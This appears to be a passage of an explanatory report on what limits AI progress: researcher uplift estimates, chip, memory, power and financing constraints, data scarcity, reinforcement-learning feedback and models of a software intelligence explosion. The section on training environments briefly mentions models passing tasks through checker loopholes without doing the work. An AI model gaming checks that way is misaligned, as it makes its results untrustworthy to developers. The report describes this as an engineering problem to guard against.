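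In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know the research on such overestimates, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and judged that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may not be typical.

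People have misjudged even whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. Such trials are now hard to run. When METR (2026) attempted a second one, more developers dropped out of the comparison because they expected AI to help them a lot, although lower pay probably contributed. Some also chose different kinds of task when they had AI, so the time saved in the trial may not match the value gained.

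### An estimate from lines of code

Records of output do not depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July 2026, METR researcher Kwa used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's effective output.

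Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI speeds up only coding. With a Cobb-Douglas function, they keep dividing their time equally, so they write eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work. Output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83.

This number depends surprisingly little on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work. The table gives Kwa's results for several values of σ, along with the change in other work that follows from the time shares.

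| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Other work, compared with before | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 1.93 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 1 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 0.34 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 0.10 | 3.07 |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding and more on the other work. To produce eight times the code in less time, they must code enormously faster. When σ is high, they spend more time coding and less on the other work, so a smaller speed-up is enough. In both cases, the change in other work roughly offsets the change in the value of the extra code.

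This is partly luck, because near σ = 1 the two effects cancel when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to the 8-fold rise used here. Raising σ from 1 to 1.1 changes the uplift by only about 0.2%. Had code output risen 30-fold, the same change in σ would have raised the uplift by 6%. The estimate is far more sensitive to the share of time spent coding before AI, for which Kwa has only informal guesses. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.87 at a 30% share and 4.29 at 70%.

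Fixed proportions are impossible in this model. If every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, researchers could use more code only by doing more of that work. Even if coding took no time and they spent the whole day on the other work, they could at most double it, so code output could at most double too.

The same reasoning gives Kwa a lower limit for σ. A σ of 0.5 would mean that coding had become 23 times as fast and took up only 17% of researchers' time. Kwa thinks the speed-up is smaller and the share larger, which puts σ at 0.5 or above. This estimate relies on a guess about how Anthropic's staff spend their time, which the company could measure. It also covers only the mix of tasks within a researcher's job, so it isn't evidence about how well researchers can substitute for experiment compute.

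The estimate also doesn't settle which kind of work is binding. In this model, the share of time spent coding equals coding's output elasticity, so shares of 17% and 83% are both compatible with nearly the same uplift. If researchers now spend much less of their time coding than before, other work has become the bottleneck.

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up for important code is the cube root of the speed-up for unimportant code, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66.

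AI may also write more lines for the same task. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. The lower limit on σ would fall to about 0.4 under Kwa's other assumptions. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output per person was only 2.5 times the old level.

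Some of the code may have little value, and some researchers may write it because working with agents is fun. Kwa cannot quantify either effect but notes that the model already accounts for diminishing returns to extra code. Nate Rush, a METR colleague, gives these objections more weight. Rush argues that if the code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be about 1.6.

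Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and the original 2.83 could instead be too low. If AI also made all other research work 1.3 times as fast, it would rise to 3.22. Still, two fairly modest corrections are enough to bring the estimate below 2. The code figures are good evidence of a substantial uplift, but not of one above 2.

In any case, AI progress would speed up by less than the researcher uplift, because it also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt that raises researcher uplift to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 would speed up R&D by a factor of 1.77 if compute stayed the same.

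### When the bottleneck moves

The result of any of these tests can also go out of date, because relieving one bottleneck exposes another. At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. An automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before it enters the codebase.

In Kwa's model with σ = 0.5, the output elasticity of code falls from 0.5 to 0.17 as code output grows eightfold. A forecaster who measured the elasticity before the increase and assumed it was constant would expect another doubling of code to raise research output by 41%. In the model, the gain would be 9% if other work stayed the same.

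## The supply of compute: chips, power, money and time

The supply of compute has its own bottlenecks, which change over time. Training a model requires chips, a data centre, electricity and the money to pay for them. None of these can replace another, because a chip is useless without both memory and power.

In the short run, the supply of compute is therefore close to the fixed-proportions case (σ = 0), where the scarcest input limits output. Suppose the industry has enough processor parts in one quarter for 10 million chips, enough packaging for 5 million and enough memory for 4 million. It can make 4 million chips. Doubling the packaging would add none, and doubling the memory would add only 1 million, because packaging would then run out.

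The proportions are less rigid over several years. Designers can choose chips that need less of a scarce part, and operators can get more out of the chips they have. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Packaging, memory and logic

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the computing, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon, a process called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Meanwhile, memory became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it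 to remain so through 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of the packaging and memory that AI chips need, but only about 12% of the advanced logic. Makers of phones and computers bought most of the remaining logic, so the AI chip designers could get more by outbidding them. Getting more packaging or memory required new production lines.

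The 90% figure is better evidence of a packaging shortage than of a memory shortage. Epoch AI compares the use of packaging with TSMC's estimated capacity, but it compares purchases of memory with total memory sales. Since almost all HBM goes into AI chips, the designers would buy most of what was sold even in a glut. Stronger evidence of a memory shortage is that all three suppliers are effectively sold out and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

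Prices also suggest a memory shortage. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of AI chip component costs between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. But newer chips also contain more memory, which may explain some of the shift. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. Microsoft's budget is clearer evidence, because higher component prices increase its spending without adding compute. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that these higher prices account for about $25 billion, or 13%, of the company's planned capital spending for fiscal 2026.

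Packaging is still in short supply, though less so than before. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites estimates from the market researcher TrendForce that the shortfall would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026. As long as memory is scarcer than packaging, closing that gap would not increase chip output. A new packaging line takes 12 to 18 months to reach high volume, according to the website Live in the Future. Adding memory and logic capacity takes longer because it requires new factories. The blogger Alderson expects large amounts of new factory capacity only from 2028.

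Logic chips may be the next bottleneck. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced manufacturing process, and AI will take a larger share of that process's output, leaving AI companies less capacity to gain by outbidding other customers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more. Even existing factories can't quickly increase the supply of finished chips, because they make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the chips ship.

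### Data centres and electricity

Builders can take one of the largest data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record computing capacity every seven. Power has therefore grown about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.3-fold, so the power needed per unit of compute has been falling by about 30% a year.

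Energy capacity grows only 15% a year, more slowly than chip production, memory bandwidth or networking. A teaching page from Stanford names energy as the current bottleneck for that reason, but the slowest-growing input is not the one that limits AI today. AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, so data centres can still take electricity from other users, much as chip designers can outbid phone makers for logic chip production. The slow growth in energy capacity will matter more once AI accounts for a large share of demand. A large new power plant takes at least three years to build after it gets its permit, longer than the data centre it would supply.

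The memory shortage is also indirect evidence that power is not the tightest constraint on compute. Companies would be unlikely to offer to pay for memory factories if they expected to lack the power to run the chips. Some regions may still run short of power, and buyers who order years ahead can misjudge how much they will have.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It considered limits on power, chips and data, as well as unavoidable delays within a training run, and found power and chips to be the two biggest obstacles. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as went into OpenAI's GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

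Training compute has so far grown somewhat faster than that, at about fivefold a year. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The 2030 figure is 400 times larger, and to reach it by the end of that year, compute would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4 onwards. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so larger runs may already have taken place.

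The study also correctly predicted that packaging and memory would limit chip production. According to The Decoder, the study expected a training run at a single site to need 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has already reached 1.1 gigawatts. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 gigawatts in 2028.

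None of this tests the forecast for its most difficult years. Epoch AI's 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the credible reasons for a slowdown. In autumn 2026 investors became nervous and the American government tightened its rules on chips.

### Whether the money will last

Five companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all except Microsoft spent more on capital goods than their operations brought in.

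The large cloud companies make up the difference by borrowing and raising new capital. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue over $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Their potential exposure, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, is slightly over $4 trillion (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread. It adds that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates.

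The Bank's warning concerns financial stability and doesn't show that AI companies are short of money today. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Companies that could not raise money would cut their spending forecasts. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised theirs despite a fall of more than 5.8% in the Nasdaq 100 share index in October, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026).

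Money could become the bottleneck later in the decade. Reuters cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of $5.5 trillion in AI capital spending by 2030, including $900 billion in 2026. If the total covers 2026 through 2030, spending would average $1.15 trillion a year after 2026, growing only about 10% a year.

The 2.5-fold yearly growth in new computing capacity has come mainly from higher spending. The four chip designers' spending on components rose 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, from $22 billion to $52 billion. If spending grows only 10% a year, each dollar will have to buy 2.3 times as much compute as it did the year before to keep up that pace. Unless chips get cheaper extraordinarily fast, either J.P. Morgan's forecast is too low or compute growth will slow sharply before 2030.

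Finance can also tighten faster than the other stages, since investors can change their minds in a week, while a factory takes years to build. But tighter funding would take time to affect the supply of compute, because manufacturers have already started making the chips that will ship next quarter.

### The export rule of November 2026

American law also limits the supply of compute for Chinese companies. The United States already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

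According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly a thousandth of the computing power at New Carlisle. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

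Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, usually releases a major model every six months. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the sources are right, Moonshot could not quickly make up for the lost chips with more researchers, better algorithms or domestic hardware. Its earlier reliance on rented chips abroad also fits one of Santos and Hani's signs of a binding input, that firms work to get around the shortage.

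The doubling is much less informative about compute's output elasticity, because the share of its compute that Moonshot would lose is not public. If the rate of releases is a fair measure of output, the elasticity is 1 if a 50% cut in compute halves that rate, 0.5 if it takes a 75% cut, and 0.3 if it takes a 90% cut. Even if the share were known, the result of such a drastic cut would not carry over to an American company with far more chips, where compute's elasticity may well be lower.

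A release also requires a full training run, which a shortage of chips can delay even when the company has plenty of well-tested ideas. The longer gap is therefore not evidence that experiment compute limits Moonshot's research. To what extent additional research labour could make up for a shortage of experiment compute is a separate question.

Chinese developers are also losing a second input, because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.ai's next flagship model is late partly for this reason, one of the unnamed sources told The Business Times, and the chip rule could delay it further. Z.ai has released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size, so developers can offset some of the shortage through better model design.

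The rule leaves the world's stock of chips unchanged, so compute that Chinese customers lose can become available elsewhere. Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rent for a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The rule may have contributed to that fall, but so may the arrival of Rubin chips and the drop in AI shares.

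### What can change in days, months and years

If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and old chips stay in use, the installed total grows by about 8% a month, or 26% a quarter. Hardly anyone can speed this up at short notice. Even if manufacturers shipped 20% more than planned next quarter, that would raise the installed total at the end of the quarter by only 4%. Google's chip partner Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, but it takes 16 weeks to get from making a logic die to shipping the chip, so factories must have started on most of those chips in the second quarter or earlier.

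A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total if the company takes a larger share. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled, according to Epoch AI. This can't continue indefinitely, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together already used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If all three kept growing at OpenAI's pace while the world's stock kept tripling each year, they would be using all of it within about five years.

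When demand for compute outruns supply over a few months, companies have to ration it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. *Silicon ceiling* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic began limiting access to its tools at busy times, and that OpenAI shut its video generator Sora to free computing power for other uses.

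A company can move chips between uses within days, because the chips are already running. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's electricity in 2025. A company with that split could double its experiment compute by postponing its training runs, without adding any chips. OpenAI has moved chips between uses in this way. Over a few months, whether a company runs short of experiment compute depends largely on how much it is willing to take from its customers and its next model. Over several years, it depends on how many memory and logic factories the industry builds, and on whether investors keep paying for them.

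## Training data and checkable feedback

Extra chips let a company train a larger model, but a larger model also needs more to learn from. For years that meant more text, mostly from the web. Developers now also need tasks with answers that a computer can check, and these are scarce for different reasons than text is.

### How data limits a model

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. A model with a loss of L gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L), taking the geometric mean over the whole text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed this formula for the loss:

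L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. Increasing N shrinks the second term, and increasing D shrinks the third. If D is fixed, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model is.

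The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published fitted their own data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original team's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. Rounding the published exponents made the fit even worse.

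Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a hundred times as much compute is enough to train a model ten times larger on ten times the data, or one a hundred times larger on the same data.

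| Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss if data grow with the model | Loss if data stay at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 1.909 |
| 10,000 | 1.848 | 1.896 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.892 |

Without new data, the first hundredfold increase in compute still brings about three quarters of the improvement it would bring with new data, but the second brings only a third. A model with ten times Chinchilla's size and data would have a lower loss (1.886) than an infinitely large model trained on only Chinchilla's data (1.892).

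Model size and data are therefore complements. The formula implies an elasticity of substitution between 1/(1 + β) and 1/(1 + α), or about 0.73 to 0.74. At Chinchilla's size neither input clearly binds, because 1% more of either cuts the avoidable loss (everything above E) by about 0.18%. If the model is made 100 times larger but trained on the same data, 1% more data cuts the avoidable loss almost five times as much as 1% more parameters.

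These estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, over a third of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and its floor. With the original constants, the data term would be 0.142 instead of 0.075, so a fitting mistake nearly doubled the loss attributed to limited data. The form of the equation is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of size and data interact. On one set of training runs, the formula's error was less than half as large when extrapolating to more data and about a third as large when extrapolating to larger models.

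### The forecasts of when text would run out

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated when a single training run would use all public human-written text. They estimated that the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index hold about 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged 10–40% of this text good enough for training and assumed that repeating it could increase the effective supply up to fivefold, to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so the median forecast for exhaustion was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

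If training datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, doubling the amount of text on the web would delay the forecast date by only nine or ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed social media would delay it by about a year and a half, but doing so would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write wouldn't solve the shortage either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

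The early end of the forecast range has now arrived, and no publicly known training run has come close to using the whole stock. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with as much compute as Grok 4's, the largest known by mid-2026, would need about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. Many developers train smaller models on more data to make them cheaper to run, but even with five times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute would require only about 91 trillion tokens. Companies keep their datasets secret, so one of them may be closer to the limit, especially for high-quality text in a particular field.

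Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get past the shortage through synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning, so they did not predict that progress would stop in 2028.

### More compute on the same text

Web text grows about 3% a year, while pre-training compute has grown fourfold. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train models with plenty of compute but a fixed amount of text. Using only 200 million tokens, they first tried the usual remedies of making more passes over the data and training larger models. Both eventually made the loss worse because the models began to memorise the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

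This is a problem for forecasts that count on repeating data. The fivefold allowance in the 2028 forecast comes from a scaling law by Muennighoff and colleagues in which more passes over the data always help at least a little. When they estimated the law, they left out most of the runs that overfitted.

Kim and colleagues got better results with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by keeping parameters small. The best value for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43, which is higher than Chinchilla's because there was so little data. They also trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Averaging just three gave a loss below the floor for a single model of unlimited size, and with well-chosen settings the floor for an unlimited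 number of them was 3.27. The floor therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

Larger models and ensembles together could match the standard method's best result with 5.17 times less data. That figure is the limit with unlimited compute, but much of the gain comes well before that limit. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found on a different collection of web text that an ensemble's avoidable loss is roughly inversely proportional to the number of models, so eight models would achieve about seven eighths of the gain from an unlimited number. Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the benefit, so the final model doesn't have to take eight times as much compute to run.

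So compute can replace some data, and a fivefold saving would help a lot. But if the demand for data keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, needing 5.17 times less of it would delay exhaustion by only a little under two years. Nobody has published a test of the method at full scale. The experiments used about a fifty-thousandth of the data in a 10-trillion-token run, although the fitted trends suggest that the savings persist with more data. The best evidence that the method is already useful comes from a narrow field, further training on mathematical text, where an ensemble with 4 billion tokens outperformed the usual method with all 73 billion.

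Synthetic data are the other way to turn compute into training material. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly already writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so models can produce plenty of text. But a model trained on its own unchecked text gets no new information, and over repeated rounds the text can become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces this problem. Synthetic data have worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can reject wrong answers. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

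### Learning from tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning uses such checks systematically. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores every attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model produces its own training data, and the checker's scores show which of it is good. A developer needs a supply of tasks and reliable checkers for them.

Under common training methods, a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, because these methods compare the score of each attempt with the average score on the same task. If the model passes with probability p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. As models improve, they pass more tasks every time, so developers need a constant supply of harder ones.

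More compute can make up for a low pass rate but not for a bad checker. At a 1% pass rate, the model needs 100 attempts on average for one success, which is expensive but possible. But suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. If the model can solve the task half the time, 99% of the accepted attempts are real solutions. If it can solve the task only 1% of the time, about half are, and training rewards the false ones just as much. Making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. A checker that was good enough for easier tasks may therefore be useless for harder ones.

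Developers package tasks and checkers into training environments. An environment for software work might contain a written request, a copy of a program with a known fault, tools for editing and running the code, and hidden tests that check whether the repair works. One for office work might imitate an accounting system and compare its final records with the correct ones. Someone has to build the imitation, make sure the task is solvable, and close loopholes that would let a model pass without doing the work.

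Much of this work goes to outside suppliers. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, an average of $83 million each, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The total covers training environments and other services, and nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

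Lee (2026) argues in *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가*, a Korean overview of data prices, that spending is shifting from existing text to data that has to be newly created. OpenAI pays Reddit an estimated $70 million a year for its posts, about 1.4% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Licence fees understate what text is worth, because developers took much of it without paying. Anthropic later settled a lawsuit by book authors for $1.5 billion. Experts who write and judge training tasks earn $75 to $200 an hour or more, according to Mercor, a company that recruits them.

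At those rates, one human attempt at a task that takes 27 hours costs $2,000 to $5,400. If developers needed human solutions for all their tasks, the cost of each solution would rise as fast as the models' abilities. Developers can often avoid this expense because checking an answer may take far less work than finding it. For example, a program can measure how fast another program runs, whether or not any person could have made it faster.

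### Progress with and without a checker

If checkable feedback matters this much, models should improve faster on tasks that provide it. METR has tested models on tasks with and without it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It was about one hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

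Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A count of useful evaluations is a crude measure, though, because the designs could improve a great deal and the count would stay at zero until one was good enough to use.

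The growth rate for checkable tasks seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis with more realistic assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

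A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase a year. In early 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimated about the same pace and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by reassigning another 9% of its chips, but a company already at 50% can at most double it without buying more. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet and no sign that developers are running out of suitable software tasks.

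Real work has fewer clean checks than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' time horizons, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, inside AI companies with estimates based on benchmark scores. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both the internal and benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about a year and a half behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than this, and that the gap is widening. The lack of clean checks is only one possible reason for the gap. Real projects also depend on context that benchmark tasks leave out, and the companies may judge success more strictly.

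METR's finding of progress on both kinds of task rules out the simplest version of the bottleneck, in which a model learns nothing that a computer can't check. Models may have progressed on both because skills from mathematics and code carry over to other work, or because developers have found usable feedback for that work, for example by having other models grade it. If skills carry over, more compute and more software tasks would keep improving performance on all tasks. If the progress came from new feedback, further progress would depend on how good the graders are, and a model can't learn much about making arguments from a grader that is worse than people at judging them.

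### Where data still bind

In mathematics and programming, compute has largely replaced data as the binding input. A proof checker or a set of tests can check another million attempts at little cost, so the number of attempts depends mainly on how many chips a developer can spare. The supply of ordinary text is a milder constraint. It limits how much a developer gains from a larger model, and if the old trends continue, it will limit the largest training runs in about 2028. That date would be a couple of years later if the new training methods work at full scale.

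The shortage is worst where checking each answer takes time or expert judgement. Recording the movements needed to train humanoid robots costs $80 to $150 an hour, according to a supplier cited by Lee, and more chips don't speed up the recording. The same problem affects the design of good evaluations and much of alignment research.

Choosing a direction for AI research falls somewhere in between. A computer can test the choice by running an experiment, but a small experiment may mislead and a large one may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The amount of feedback therefore depends on how much compute is available for experiments.

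## Research labour against experiment compute

Suppose a company ran millions of copies of AI systems that could do everything its researchers do. It would have far more ideas, but testing them would still take chips. Would progress keep accelerating, or would it stall until the company got more chips?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI progress could plausibly sustain its own acceleration with hardware and human researchers held fixed, which is what "software intelligence explosion" means. Davidson, who co-wrote that report, considers compute bottlenecks the best objection and responds to it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Sceptics argue that researchers have to run experiments to learn which training methods work, and can make those experiments only so much more efficient. As the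 easy discoveries run out, each new one takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down, however many researchers there were.

### The idea-production equation

Whitfill and Wu put the dispute into one equation:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. K is experiment compute and L is research labour. F combines K and L into research effort through the CES function, with the weight on compute now written as γ (gamma). The constant θ (theta) sets the overall productivity of research.

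The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and is at most 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only 41% faster. The exponent φ (phi, unrelated to Jones and Tonetti's capital Φ) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. At φ = 1, constant effort improves algorithms by a constant percentage each year. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find and that percentage falls over time, and if φ is above 1, the opposite happens.

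Once an AI can fully replace a researcher, better algorithms also increase the supply of labour, because the same chips can run more copies:

L = H + A × K_inf/c

Here H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs. Whitfill and Wu hold everything except A fixed and derive the conditions for explosive growth, in which A would reach infinity in finite time.

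| Elasticity of substitution | Growth explodes if | Research effort in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| σ < 1 | φ > 1 | Stops at a ceiling set by compute |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Grows in proportion to A^(1 − γ) |
| σ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Grows in proportion to A |

For example, when φ = 0.4, λ = 0.7, γ = 2/3 and AI copies already do nearly all the research, a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises the growth rate of A by 26% if σ is above 1. It lowers the growth rate by 57% if σ is exactly 1, and by 75% if σ is below 1 and research effort has already reached its ceiling.

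When σ < 1, an explosion requires φ > 1, which is a very demanding condition. It would mean that a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But all three conditions describe the long run, so a σ slightly below 1 still allows a large speed-up before then.

The case σ = 1 has no ceiling, but it doesn't clearly favour an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which has to exceed 1 for an explosion when σ is above 1. Counts of published papers give central estimates above 1 with very wide ranges. The growth of OpenAI's compute and staff, combined with an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, gives a ratio of about 0.96.

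When σ = 1, only labour's share of research effort feeds back into the loop, so the ratio has to be multiplied by that share, 1 − γ. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, with some adjustments. Multiplying by the remaining third brings all their estimates below 1. Davidson thinks returns at σ = 1 look comfortably high enough for an explosion, so the two sides would still disagree if they settled on that value.

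### How high the ceiling is

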